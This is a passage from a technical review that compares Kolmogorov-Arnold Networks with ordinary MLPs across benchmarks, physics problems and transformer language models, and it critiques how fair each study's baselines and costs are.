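Each KAN started with a suitable shape. The researchers trained it for 1,800 steps with LBFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss, and refined its grid every 200 steps, from 3 intervals up to 1,000. They trained MLPs of various widths and depths with the same optimiser for the same number of steps.

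The KANs' typical error fell almost as fast as N⁻⁴, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters divided the error by nearly 16. The MLPs' errors fell slowly and soon levelled off. The KANs' advantage was especially clear with 100 inputs. For functions without special structure, one theory predicts that the error falls as N^(−4/d), where d is the number of inputs, so with 100 inputs, doubling the parameters would reduce the error by less than 3%.

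Liu and colleagues call this test a sanity check, because a real user would not know the right shape. They therefore tried 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, such as elliptic integrals, for which they had no exact KAN. The KANs had a width of 5, the MLPs had a width of 5 or 100, and both had two to six layers. The best KAN had a lower test error than the best MLP on all 15 functions. The improvement ranged from 13% to a factor of about 330, with a median factor of 5.5.

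KANs lost their advantage on 27 equations from the Feynman dataset, where Liu and colleagues report that KANs and MLPs performed comparably on average. In their results, a KAN had the lowest error on 18 equations, but that counts the best of three KANs for each equation: one with a shape built by hand, one pruned and one unpruned. The unpruned KAN alone beat the MLP on 13 equations and lost on 14. They suspect that these equations are too simple for KANs to help, because most are smooth or steadily rising or falling, whereas special functions often oscillate.

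The last accuracy test was solving the Poisson equation, which describes, for example, the electric potential that a set of charges produces. The loss measured how badly the network's output violated the equation at 10,000 points inside a square, and how far the output was from zero at 800 points on the boundary. A two-layer KAN of width 10, with roughly 100 parameters, reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷, while a four-layer MLP of width 100, with roughly 10,000 parameters, reached 10⁻⁵.

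The KAN's typical error was ten times smaller than the MLP's. Liu and colleagues describe the KAN as 100 times more accurate because they compare squared errors. They acknowledge that the test may be unfair to MLPs, because the exact solution, sin(πx) sin(πy²), is a short formula. Their KANs also typically took ten times as long to train as MLPs.

### What equal cost can mean

A fair comparison holds something equal, and there are at least four candidates. The number of parameters determines how much memory the network takes up. The number of FLOPs measures how much arithmetic it does. The number of epochs is the number of passes through the training data. Running time in seconds is how long the user waits, but it depends on the hardware and the quality of the code.

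Yu and colleagues worked out formulas for the first two. With $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs, $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, G intervals and splines of degree k, one layer has this many parameters:

$$\text{KAN: } d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}(G+k+3)+d_{\text{out}} \qquad \text{MLP: } d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}+d_{\text{out}}$$

For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, G = 5 and cubic splines (k = 3), the KAN has 4,096 × 11 + 64 = 45,120 parameters and the MLP has 4,160. The factor of 11 seems one too high, because each edge has eight spline coefficients and two scale factors, $w_b$ and $w_s$, but this hardly affects the comparison.

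The gap in arithmetic is much larger. An MLP needs two operations per connection, one multiplication and one addition. A KAN needs

$$9k(G+1.5k)+2G-2.5k+3$$

which is 262 for G = 5 and k = 3. Both counts leave out the fixed nonlinear function, which adds little.

Computing the bumps takes 243 of the 262 operations. The standard method builds cubic bumps from simpler ones in three rounds, with 10, 9 and 8 bumps, and each of these 27 bumps takes nine operations. Weighting the final eight bumps and adding them up takes another 15, and combining the result with the SiLU part and the node's sum takes the remaining 4.

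The formula includes a separate bump calculation for every connection, as the official code did. With a shared grid, the computer can calculate each input's bumps just once. In the 64-by-64 layer, this would reduce the count to about 23 operations per connection, or 11 times the MLP's instead of 131 times. A comparison at equal FLOPs therefore depends partly on the code, not just the network.

The size of the MLP to compare with a KAN depends on whether the two are matched on parameters or on FLOPs. An MLP layer with as many parameters as the 64-by-64 KAN layer would have about 212 inputs and 212 outputs. One with as many FLOPs, by the official count, would have about 730 of each.

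### A broad test at equal parameters and FLOPs

Yu and colleagues used these formulas to compare the two kinds of network on 28 tasks. On most of them, the MLPs had one or two hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons, and the KANs had one or two hidden layers of 2 to 16 nodes, with various grids and spline degrees. They plotted the best result each kind achieved at each cost.

| Tasks | Equal parameters | Equal FLOPs |
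|---|---|---|
| 8 tabular datasets | MLP ahead on 6, KAN on 1, 1 level | MLP ahead on 6, KAN on 1, 1 level |
| 8 image datasets | MLP ahead on all | MLP ahead on all |
| 2 audio datasets | MLP ahead on both | MLP ahead on both |
| 2 text datasets | MLP ahead on 1, KAN slightly on 1 | MLP ahead on 1 and slightly on the other |
| 8 formulas | KAN ahead on 7 | KAN ahead on 2, MLP on 1, the rest about level |

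The formulas were special functions from the original KAN paper. The result supports what Liu and colleagues found when the networks have equal parameter counts, but most of the advantage disappears at equal FLOPs. A more efficient way of computing the bumps might restore some of it.

Yu and colleagues recorded each network's best test score from any point in training, which makes the scores somewhat too high. This should have helped the KANs more, because they tried more settings for the KANs than for the MLPs. On most tasks, training lasted only 20 epochs. The MLPs for tabular, audio and text data also had normalisation layers, which the KANs lacked, though Yu and colleagues tried wider spline ranges to compensate. When they repeated the test with the LBFGS optimiser on two image and two tabular datasets, the MLP was again ahead on three and the KAN on one.

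Being narrow may have hurt the KANs' performance on images. A KAN with 16 hidden nodes has about as many first-layer parameters as an MLP with 176. The KAN has to reduce the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to 16 numbers, and its flexible curves are little help if those numbers leave out something important.

#### Splines without edges

The KANs' advantage on formulas seems to come from their splines, since Yu and colleagues' MLPs with B-spline activation functions matched or beat the KANs on all eight formulas. On two tabular datasets where ordinary MLPs had done worse than KANs, the MLPs with splines caught up. On images, splines helped little and made the network slower.

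In the tabular and image experiments, it made no significant difference whether the splines came before or after the weighted sums. Nor did it matter whether every connection had its own spline or the splines acted only on the inputs or outputs of a layer. Someone who wants only accuracy can therefore get the benefit of splines without giving every connection its own. The purpose of the separate splines is to make the network easier to read.

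### Forgetting

A network trained on one task and then another often loses its ability to do the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Liu and colleagues argued that KANs should forget less, because each spline coefficient affects only a small part of a curve.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a curve with five Gaussian peaks. The networks received the data around one peak at a time, from left to right. The KAN learned each new peak and left the earlier ones intact, while the MLP reshaped the whole curve each time. The researchers called the example extremely simple and did not know whether the result would hold with many inputs, where it is unclear what "local" means.

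Yu and colleagues ran a more standard test. They split MNIST into three tasks, the digits 0 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 9, and trained each network on them in turn, for one epoch per task. The table gives the accuracy on each group of digits after training on all three tasks, for the largest and smallest networks with matched numbers of parameters.

| Network | Digits 0–2 | Digits 3–5 | Digits 6–9 | Average |
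|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN, 0.4 million parameters | 0% | 0% | 95.1% | 31.7% |
| MLP, 0.4 million parameters | 74.5% | 64.6% | 87.7% | 75.6% |
| KAN, 0.1 million parameters | 0% | 0% | 61.2% | 20.4% |
| MLP, 0.1 million parameters | 58.2% | 57.7% | 72.8% | 62.9% |

An accuracy of 0% is worse than guessing, so the KANs had completely stopped giving the earlier digits as answers. The same happened at every size, and also when Yu and colleagues matched FLOPs. Learning the last task more thoroughly could explain why the larger KANs forgot more than the ordinary networks, but not why the smaller ones did, since they also did worse on the last task.

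The two experiments probably gave different results because their tasks' inputs overlap to different degrees. Each Gaussian peak has its own stretch of the x-axis and therefore its own spline coefficients. A 3 and an 8 use many of the same pixels with similar brightness, so learning one changes coefficients used to recognize the other. If so, KANs resist forgetting only when new data lie in a part of the input range that the old data did not use.

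### Physics problems and noisy data

KANs do better in several later comparisons. *Singularity Formation* (2026) adds a stronger competitor, an MLP that also receives sines and cosines of its inputs at random frequencies. These extra inputs help it learn rapid variations, which ordinary MLPs learn poorly. The competing networks were either as wide as the KAN or about three times as wide. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so the wider networks had about as many as a KAN with G = 10. The KAN still reproduced its target more accurately. Refining only the first layer's grid to G = 100 improved the KAN significantly and added little training time.

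*MLPs and KANs for data-driven learning in physical problems* (2025) reports that KANs also beat MLPs on a range of physics tasks when both networks are shallow. According to the same paper, Shukla and colleagues (2024) found only limited benefits from KANs in operator learning, where a network learns to turn one function into another.

Studies have not settled whether KANs or ordinary networks (MLPs) are better for differential equations. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) notes that studies that emphasise fairness often contradict each other. KANs and MLPs are hard to compare because "KAN" covers many different networks. In a comparison by Farea and Celebi, which the guide cites, the best type of curve (B-spline, Fourier or Gaussian, for example) varied with the equation.

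Noise is a problem for KANs. Almost all of the original accuracy tests used exact values of a function, where a finer grid can keep reducing the error. With noisy data, a fine grid can also fit the noise, as Wang and colleagues found in their work on spectral bias. Shen and colleagues (2025), cited in a later version of *P1-KAN* (2024), also report that KANs become less effective on noisy functions.

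### Winning with a larger network

*Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for KANs on everyday data. It compared KANs with ordinary networks on 12 tabular datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a student will drop out or whether a mushroom is edible. The KAN was more accurate on nine of them. On average it was 1.8 percentage points ahead, and its largest lead was on a yeast protein dataset, where its accuracy was 47.6% against the ordinary network's 39.5%.

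This result seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, but the two networks were far from equal in size or training time. On nine of the datasets, both had two hidden layers of 16, so the KAN had about 16 times as many parameters, although the paper describes the two configurations as equivalent in parameter count. The KAN also took 50 to 320 times as long to train. On the mushroom data, it took 629 seconds and the ordinary network took 2.

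Toledo and colleagues also put the MLP at a disadvantage by training it with dropout, which switched off a random fifth of its neurons at each step, while training the KAN without it. Dropout often helps large networks, but a layer of 16 neurons may need all of them. They tuned neither network because they wanted to compare them in their default state.

On the other three datasets, where each example can have several labels, the MLP had wider layers than the KAN. The KAN still had four to five times as many parameters, but the MLP was more accurate on two of the three. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this does not prove that size explains the KAN's lead elsewhere. Training a larger MLP on the first nine datasets would have been a simple way to test this.

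Toledo and colleagues conclude that KANs suit applications where accuracy matters most, such as medical diagnosis, and MLPs suit those with limited computing power. The first recommendation does not follow from the experiment, because the KAN had 16 times as many parameters as the MLP and the study did not test whether a larger MLP would do even better.

### Air pressure on a wing

In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction*, Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) compared networks with the opposite imbalance, as their KAN was about a hundredth the size of the MLP. The networks had to predict the air pressure at 597 points around a wing's cross-section from the wing's speed and angle. The researchers had 98 computationally demanding flow simulations and used 39 for training.

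The best KAN used Chebyshev polynomials instead of B-splines and had 6,875 parameters, compared with 725,249 for the MLP, which came from an earlier study. The KAN did slightly better than the MLP on the validation data, which the researchers had used to choose the KAN's settings, but worse on the test data. Its typical test error was 0.0346, compared with 0.0311 for the MLP, and its average absolute error was about 60% higher. It tended to smooth out the sudden jump in pressure at a shock wave.

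The KAN was 100 times smaller than the large MLP and only slightly less accurate. But the large MLP may have been much larger than necessary, so Jaraiz and colleagues also trained smaller ones. Those with about as many parameters as the KAN came close to its accuracy, although most were slightly worse. The best small MLPs had 11 hidden layers like the large MLP, but with narrower layers, whereas the KAN needed only two. The comparison may have favored the KAN, because the researchers searched widely for its settings but varied only the depth and width of the small MLPs.

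The KAN's training loss levelled off after about 50 epochs, far sooner than the MLP's. But it was harder to find settings that let the KAN train at all. Only 312 of 2,472 randomly chosen combinations converged, and most of the others failed because their gradients grew out of control. Even with the best settings, the KAN gave very poor results for some random seeds, while the MLP was fairly insensitive to the seed. A comparison should include the time spent searching for the KAN's settings, which a table of parameters or training times leaves out.

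*KAN-Dreamer* (Shi and Luan, 2025) puts KANs into DreamerV3, a system that learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside it. An adapted version of FastKAN replaces the small MLPs that predict the next reward and whether the episode will continue. On one task, making a simulated figure walk, the new version needed as little data as the original and trained as fast. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that KANs need not be slow when they use simple curves and make up only a small part of a system.

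### How tuning the MLP changes the result

Hashimoto, Murata and Ogiwara (2026) make the most careful comparison so far in *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark*. In the Skyrme model of nuclear physics, protons and neutrons are twists in a field that fills space. The number of twists, B, is a whole number equal to the total number of protons and neutrons. A network takes a position as input and returns the value of the field there. Training lowers the field's total energy, so a lower energy means a better solution.

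For B = 2, the researchers gave every network the same approximate solution, with an energy of 2.41627, to improve. They trained KANs and MLPs in 24 combinations of width and depth, with five random seeds each. The MLPs used either tanh (an S-shaped function) or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU). The table gives the average energies.

| What the networks had in common | KAN | MLP with tanh | MLP with GELU |
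|---|---|---|---|
| Same learning rate and epochs, best shape | 2.35705 | 2.35794 | 2.35720 |
| Same epochs, best learning rate for each | 2.35700 | 2.35743 | 2.35705 |
| 30 seconds of training | 2.35722 | 2.35781 | 2.35712 |
| 120 seconds of training | 2.35703 | 2.35711 | 2.35699 |

With the default settings, the KAN beats the tanh network by about 0.0009. Changing the tanh network's activation function to GELU reduces the gap to 0.00014, and choosing the best learning rate for each network reduces it to 0.00005. About 94% of the KAN's apparent advantage therefore came from the settings. After 30 seconds of training, the GELU network is ahead, and after 120 seconds the difference is too small to be conclusive.

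Hashimoto and colleagues then made the problem harder by having the networks find the lowest-energy arrangement from separate lumps in random positions, without an approximate solution. A run counted as a success if it passed several physical checks, kept the right number of twists and came within 1% of the published energy.

When both networks had about 8,000 parameters and trained for 20,000 epochs, the KAN succeeded in 19 of 20 runs for B = 3, compared with 13 for the GELU network. For B = 4, the KAN succeeded in 11 runs and the GELU network in 6. With about 13,000 parameters, there was no clear difference. Hashimoto and colleagues treat the KAN's lead in the smaller networks as a trend, because it would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

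The result changed when both networks had equal training time. An epoch took about four times as long for the KAN as for the MLP. For B = 4, with 160 seconds each, the smaller KAN succeeded in 3 of 20 runs and the larger GELU MLP in 10. With 660 seconds each, the KAN succeeded in 11 and the MLP in all 20.

These times are more favorable to the KAN than those in most studies, because Hashimoto and colleagues used their own KAN code, which ran 3 to 24 times faster than the official software. They also cite another version that is 67 to 85 times faster. The tenfold slowdown in the original paper is therefore not a fixed property of KANs.

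The comparison may still be slightly unfair to KANs, because Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the MLP's activation function but kept the KAN at G = 5 with cubic splines. In a few extra runs, the KAN's energy fell as the grid became finer, so tuning the grid might restore part of its lead, though a finer grid would also add parameters.

Splines also made the energy harder to calculate precisely, because a cubic spline's third derivative jumps at the grid points. In the harder test, recalculating the energy with more sample points changed it by up to 0.00029 for the KANs and at most 0.000005 for the MLPs. The KANs' changes were too small to affect which runs succeeded, but they matter to a physicist who wants the energy to five decimal places.

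Hashimoto and colleagues found KANs safer to use without tuning, because they performed well and their results varied less between seeds. Jaraiz and colleagues found the opposite. The types of curve may explain part of the difference. A Chebyshev coefficient, unlike a B-spline coefficient, affects the whole curve, so errors may build up more easily from layer to layer. The aerodynamics study also tried much wider layers, which may have made some of its KANs harder to train.

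### When each network has the advantage

KANs do best on exact or nearly exact data from a smooth function of a few inputs, especially one that oscillates. Their advantage is clearest when the user limits the number of parameters, for example because memory is scarce. It is smaller when both networks train for the same number of epochs and the MLP has a good activation function. MLPs are better for images and sound, and usually when the limit is on training time. They also did better on tabular data in the one broad comparison that gave both networks equal resources.

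Much of the published advantage of KANs would probably shrink if more researchers tuned their MLPs, though the evidence for this comes mainly from the Skyrme model. A tanh network with an untuned learning rate is a weak baseline. Comparisons can also be unfair to KANs, since slow code can make the network itself look worse than it is.

For someone who wants to read the network, a KAN only needs to be accurate enough at a size that a person can inspect, even if it loses these comparisons. Few of the comparisons after 2024 tested this. The smaller KAN in the Skyrme study has 880 curves, and no formula is known for the solutions it had to find, so the researchers could not check whether its curves mean anything. The readable KANs in the original paper had a handful of curves, and on the Feynman equations even unpruned KANs were no more accurate than MLPs.

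## Kolmogorov–Arnold layers in transformers and language models

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward block then processes each position separately. The block is normally an MLP that expands its input, for example from 768 numbers to 3,072, and then shrinks it back to 768. Researchers usually put a KAN into a transformer by replacing this MLP and leaving the attention layers unchanged.

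Some researchers who use KAN layers in transformers want a more accurate model, and others want one they can read. So far these aims have led to different designs, because the KAN layers that work best in transformers give up the separate curve on every connection.

### Why a direct swap fails

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer*, first tried directly replacing MLPs with KANs in vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. They trained on ImageNet-1K, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The smallest ViT classified 72.7% of images correctly with MLPs but only 64.9% with KANs, although the KAN version had more than twice as many parameters. In the largest ViT, training with KANs failed.

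They name three obstacles. One is that B-splines are poorly suited to graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs are fastest when they do the same simple operation on many numbers at once, but the bumps are calculated recursively and locally, which does not fit this pattern.

KANs also need a separate function for every connection. A feed-forward block with the widths above has 4.7 million connections, so a KAN of the same size would need 4.7 million functions in every transformer layer.

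The last obstacle is initialisation, the choice of random starting values. A deep network trains best if the values passing through it start out with about the same variance in every layer. If each layer doubled the variance, ten layers would multiply it by about a thousand. Yang and Wang calculate that a KAN with the simplest splines turns an input variance of 1 into about 1.07. However, their calculation seems to include the random start of only one spline, and a node adds up hundreds. If the coefficients start with a standard deviation of 0.1, as Yang and Wang assume, 384 splines feeding one node contribute a variance of 3.84 by themselves.

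### Rational functions shared in groups

Yang and Wang call their replacement layer GR-KAN, short for group-rational KAN, and a transformer that uses it a KAT. Instead of a B-spline, each curve is a ratio of two polynomials:

$$F(x) = \frac{a_0 + a_1x + \dots + a_5x^5}{1 + |b_1x + \dots + b_4x^4|}$$

The denominator is always at least 1, so the function is finite for every input. Computing it takes 21 operations, compared with 204 for a cubic B-spline on three intervals.

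To avoid a separate function for every connection, Yang and Wang divide a layer's inputs into eight groups. All the connections from one group use the same function, and each connection multiplies it by its own weight:

$$x'_q = \sum_p w_{qp}\,F_{g(p)}(x_p)$$

Here g(p) is the group that input p belongs to. The computer now calculates F once per input instead of once per connection, and the rest is an ordinary matrix multiplication. The eight groups also share the numerator, so only 38 numbers determine the shapes of all the curves in a layer, six for the numerator and four for each group's denominator.

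For the initialisation, they choose the variance of the weights so that a layer's output starts with the same variance as its input. With $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs, this requires

$$\operatorname{Var}(w) = \frac{1}{d_{\text{in}}}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{\mathbb{E}[F(x)^2]}$$

ReLU, for example, sets half of the values to zero, which halves the average square, so the weights need twice the variance. The first GR-KAN layer in each block starts with F(x) ≈ x, and the second with F close to Swish, another name for SiLU. The block therefore starts out as an ordinary MLP with Swish activation. This also makes it possible to copy the weights of a trained ViT into a KAT and continue training.

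Yang and Wang tested these changes in different combinations on the smallest model:

| Curves | Shared in groups | Matched initialisation | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-splines | No | No | 64.9% | 43 hours |
| B-splines | Yes | No | 62.2% | 20 hours |
| B-splines | Yes | Yes | 73.0% | 20 hours |
| Rational | No | Yes | 74.8% | 38 hours |
| Rational | Yes | No | 53.2% | 12 hours |
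| Rational | Yes | Yes | 74.6% | 12 hours |

Initialisation made by far the largest difference to accuracy, adding 10.8 percentage points with shared B-splines and 21.4 with shared rational functions. Sharing lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points and cut training time by two thirds. Rational functions were slightly more accurate than B-splines. They also trained faster, partly because Yang and Wang wrote special GPU code for them and not for the splines.

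The table doesn't include separate B-splines with matched initialisation, the combination that matters most for readability. The KAN with separate splines in the first row performed badly, but much of that may have come from its starting values.

### Results on ImageNet

Yang and Wang compared three sizes of KAT with ViT and with DeiT, which has the same architecture as ViT but a better training recipe. The sizes in the table apply to every model except the direct swap, which had more than twice as many parameters.

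| Parameters | ViT | DeiT | Direct swap | KAT | KAT from a trained ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 million | 72.7% | 72.2% | 64.9% | 74.6% | 75.7% |
| 22.1 million | 78.8% | 79.8% | 62.9% | 81.2% | 82.0% |
| 86.6 million | 79.1% | 81.8% | Failed | 82.3% | 82.8% |

DeiT is the fairer baseline, because the KATs mostly followed its training recipe. KAT leads DeiT by 2.4 points at the smallest size, 1.4 at the middle size and 0.5 at the largest. The paper's text gives the lead over the middle-sized DeiT as 2.4 points, but that is the lead over the ViT of that size. The models in the last column also benefited from the ViT's earlier training, so that column does not compare models at equal training compute.

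Some of KAT's lead may not come from GR-KAN. The KATs used a method from 2023 to initialise their attention layers, while DeiT's recipe dates from 2021. Yang and Wang also gave the smallest ViT's ordinary MLP a learnable rational activation function, which raised the model's accuracy from 72.7% to 73.6%, almost half of the improvement that KAT achieved.

Results on other tasks are also favourable. In an object detector, the small KAT scored 3.0 points higher than a comparable ViT, and the base-sized KAT scored 1.4 points higher. In a transformer for tabular data, GR-KAN improved results on 14 of 15 datasets, with an average gain of 0.9 points across all 15.

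### What is left to read

Because connections share curves, the middle-sized KAT has only 192 curves for the roughly 14 million connections in its feed-forward blocks (12 blocks, with two layers each and eight groups per layer). A person could easily look at all 192, but the curves do not show how connections in the same group differ. That information is in the weights, as it is in an MLP.

When Yang and Wang plotted the 192 curves, those within a layer looked alike, and most were close to the straight line F(x) = x. They take this as a sign that the model learns fairly simple operations. But half the curves started as that line, so many may just have changed little during training.

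Yang and Wang acknowledge that GR-KAN is "not a pure KAN model". They describe it as a hybrid that can also be seen as an MLP with a learned activation function before the weighted sum. Their accuracy results support using learned activation functions in transformers, but provide little evidence about whether a transformer can have a readable curve on every connection.

### Why KAT was slow to train

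Raffel and Chen (2025) found in *FlashKAT* that KATs took 102 to 123 times as long per training step as ViTs of the same size, even though GR-KAN needs only slightly more arithmetic than an MLP.

To find out why, they made the GPU repeat the arithmetic in the rational functions up to eight times. The running time did not change, so arithmetic was not the bottleneck. Almost all the time went into the backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter. For one layer of rational functions, the forward pass took 5 milliseconds and the backward pass more than a second.

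The delay came from updating the rational functions' coefficients. Every value that passes through a rational function affects how its coefficients should change. In Raffel and Chen's test, about 155 million values contributed to the updates of 80 coefficients. The original code added each contribution to the GPU's main memory separately. Only one thread at a time can change a given number there, so the GPU spent most of its time waiting.

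FlashKAT adds up the contributions within a block of threads before sending one total to main memory. This made the backward pass for the rational functions 140 times faster and KAT's overall training 72 to 86 times faster. It also reduced rounding errors in the updates about a hundredfold. The retrained models were as accurate as the original KATs, which confirms Yang and Wang's accuracy figures. FlashKAT still processed 27% to 30% fewer images per second than a ViT.

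The original KAT may not have been this slow for everyone. Yang and Wang report that training the smallest KAT for 300 passes through ImageNet took 12 hours. At the speed Raffel and Chen measured, finishing in that time would require about a hundred of their H200 GPUs, so the two teams probably timed different code or used very different hardware.

### Every curve in a small language model

Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, studied readability and performance separately. For readability, they used KANs with a separate B-spline on every connection. They trained the model, which had about 10 million parameters, on GuppyLM, a set of 60,000 short exchanges with a chatbot with the personality of a fish.

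Each of the six feed-forward blocks was a single KAN layer with 384 inputs and 384 outputs, giving 147,456 curves per block and 884,736 in total. Viewing them all at one per second would take a person ten days without a break, so Alves and Vicente had a program reconstruct and measure them.

They first checked how far each curve f was from the best-fitting straight line, relative to the size of the curve:

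$$\text{NLS}(f) = \frac{\lVert f - f_{\text{line}}\rVert}{\lVert f\rVert}$$

They counted a curve as nonlinear if this score exceeded 0.1, and 87.8% of the curves qualified. Only 0.4% were practically inactive. The measurements were nearly the same for KANs trained with other random seeds and for five trained on a different text dataset.

The 87.8% does not show that the model learned anything, because 88.7% of the curves in an untrained KAN were also nonlinear. It also does not distinguish KANs from MLPs. When Alves and Vicente varied one input of an MLP block and recorded each output, the median score was 0.268, close to the KAN's 0.281. However, the KAN's curves are parts of its computation, while the MLP's curves only describe what happens when the other inputs are held at zero, which is not how the network runs.

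#### Simple curves on a coarse grid

Alves and Vicente then took the 50 most active curves in each block and tried to fit each one with one of six simple functions, such as a straight line, a cubic polynomial or tanh. Within the grid's input range, 93.3% of the curves had an almost perfect fit (R² above 0.99). In an untrained KAN the share was about 63%, so training made the curves simpler.

But the grid had only two intervals. A cubic spline on two intervals consists of two cubic pieces that join smoothly, and a single cubic polynomial will often be close to it. Cubic polynomials were indeed the most common match. Alves and Vicente therefore trained KANs with finer grids and repeated the measurements:

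| Grid size | Validation loss | Variation explained by four basic shapes | Most active curves that match a simple function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 75% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 62% | 1% |

The third column shows how well mixtures of four basic shapes can reproduce all the curves in a block. With a grid size of 2, every curve is a mixture of the same six functions (five bumps and SiLU), so four shapes can reproduce the curves almost completely even before training. With finer grids, the curves became more varied, and far fewer matched a simple function.

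Alves and Vicente conclude that the simplicity comes from the coarse grid and is not a general property of KANs in language models. They rule out poor training as the cause of the decline in simplicity on finer grids because they consider the first three losses comparable. But the loss rose by 0.083 between grid sizes 2 and 10, while the best B-spline KAN and the ordinary MLP differed by only 0.011 on the same data. Poor training may explain part of the decline at grid size 10, and the network with grid size 20 clearly failed to train. However, most of the decline had already happened at grid size 5, where the loss was only slightly higher than at grid size 2.

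The coarsest grid also had the lowest loss, so simpler curves did not make this model less accurate. That gives a user who wants to read the curves a good reason to choose a coarse grid, although much of the simplicity comes from the grid itself.

The input to each curve is an unnamed hidden quantity inside the transformer, so even a simple curve is not an explanation. The formula test covered only 300 of the 884,736 curves. Unlike Gao and colleagues in their work on weight-sparse transformers, Alves and Vicente did not follow a computation from curve to curve. They note that claims about circuits would need further experiments.

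#### Removing curves

The measurements did help identify curves that the model hardly needed. When Alves and Vicente ranked all the curves by activity and removed the least active 20% to 25%, the loss rose by less than 0.005. Removing 10% at random did more damage than removing the least active 30%.

They ran a similar test on an MLP, ranking its hidden neurons by how active they were on real data. Removing 40% of the neurons raised the loss by 0.029, compared with 0.021 for removing 40% of the KAN's curves. The MLP started with a lower loss, and its loss was still slightly lower after pruning (0.299 compared with 0.302).

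The KAN's slightly gentler degradation may also come from the type of pruning. Alves and Vicente removed single connections from the KAN but whole neurons from the MLP, and it is usually easier to find connections that a network can do without than neurons. Pruning single weights in the MLP would have been a closer comparison. One practical advantage of the KAN is that its connections can be ranked from the curves alone, whereas ranking the MLP's neurons required running the model on data.

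### Do KAN layers make better language models?

Alves and Vicente trained transformers on BabyLM Strict-Small, a collection of about 10 million words that includes speech to children, to compare their performance. They tested four types of feed-forward block most thoroughly, using ten random seeds for each and about 13.8 million parameters per model. The two conventional blocks were a GELU MLP and SwiGLU, the usual choice in large language models today. SwiGLU calculates two weighted sums for each hidden neuron, passes one through Swish and multiplies the result by the other. The other two blocks were GR-KAN and a similar layer with Chebyshev polynomials, also shared within eight groups.

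The models then took three tests that involve choosing the more likely of two texts. BLiMP, also used in the TopoLM study, tests grammar. The BLiMP supplement adds more sentence pairs, and EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world. Guessing gives 50% on all three.

| Feed-forward block | Validation loss | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% | 50.2% |
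| Chebyshev | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| GR-KAN | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| MLP with GELU | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% | 49.8% |

Both KAN variants had a lower validation loss than the MLP, and with ten seeds the difference is very unlikely to be chance. SwiGLU's loss was lower still. This may limit what the ImageNet results show, because Yang and Wang compared KAT only with ordinary MLP blocks. GR-KAN can beat a plain MLP and still do worse than the block people would use in practice.

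The BLiMP scores were all within 0.7 points of one another. GR-KAN's lead over the MLP was statistically significant, but the MLP scored highest on the BLiMP supplement. All the models scored around chance on EWoK, so it cannot separate them. Alves and Vicente conclude that no type of block had a consistent advantage, although they did not run a formal test of equivalence.

None of the four blocks in the table has a separate curve on every connection. B-spline KANs, the kind whose curves Alves and Vicente had measured, do, but they scored only about 59% on a shorter version of BLiMP, where the four blocks scored about 63%. Two other designs with separate functions on their connections also scored about 59%. The KANs that matched the MLP were therefore not the ones with the most curves to read. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the B-spline KAN, however, because its feed-forward block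 did not expand its input as the MLP did, and the corresponding model on the fish data was about 15% smaller than the MLP model.

The KAN variants were also slower. On an Nvidia A6000 GPU, the Chebyshev block took 5.5 times as long as the MLP to compute its outputs, and GR-KAN took 4.5 times as long, with almost the same amount of arithmetic. Alves and Vicente think closing the gap would require custom GPU code. FlashKAT shows that such code can help substantially, at least in training.

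### Two larger runs

Alves and Vicente also trained two larger types of model, with only one run for each setting. The first used MLPEdge, a layer that keeps the KAN's separate function on each connection but makes it a tiny MLP instead of a spline. They trained this model, which had 125 million parameters (about the size of GPT-2 small), on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity was 20.96, worse than the 16.58 of an MLP transformer of the same size, and training took 14.9 hours compared with 13.3.

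The second test used GR-KAN in models with about 286 million parameters, trained on 1.3 billion tokens of the ClimbMix dataset. It measured bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of new text (lower is better), and CORE, a combined score on a range of tasks (higher is better).

| Feed-forward block | Bits per byte | CORE | Tokens per second in training |
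|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 0.846 | 0.154 | 508,000 |
| GR-KAN, 4 groups | 0.890 | 0.128 | 290,000 |
| GR-KAN, 8 groups | 0.903 | 0.116 | 290,000 |

SwiGLU was clearly ahead on quality and speed. The GR-KAN with fewer groups, and therefore fewer distinct curves, did better than the one with more, but each was run only once, so this doesn't establish a trend.

Part of GR-KAN's deficit seems to come from how it was trained. Alves and Vicente continued training the four-group version with lower learning rates and a limit on update size, and it reached 0.862 bits per byte after about twice as many steps in total. They did not continue training the SwiGLU model, so the comparison is not fair, but GR-KAN still scored worse than SwiGLU had after about half the steps.

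### Other attempts

*GPT Meets Graphs and KAN Splines* (2025) adds KAN modules to GPT-2, which has already learned language, and fine-tunes it with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices. The tasks were sentiment classification, paraphrase detection and sonnet writing. A hybrid of KAN and LoRA did not beat a well-tuned version of LoRA alone, which is a stronger control than an untuned baseline. Because the experiment only tests KANs as a way to adapt a finished model, it doesn't show how well they would replace the MLPs in a model trained from scratch.

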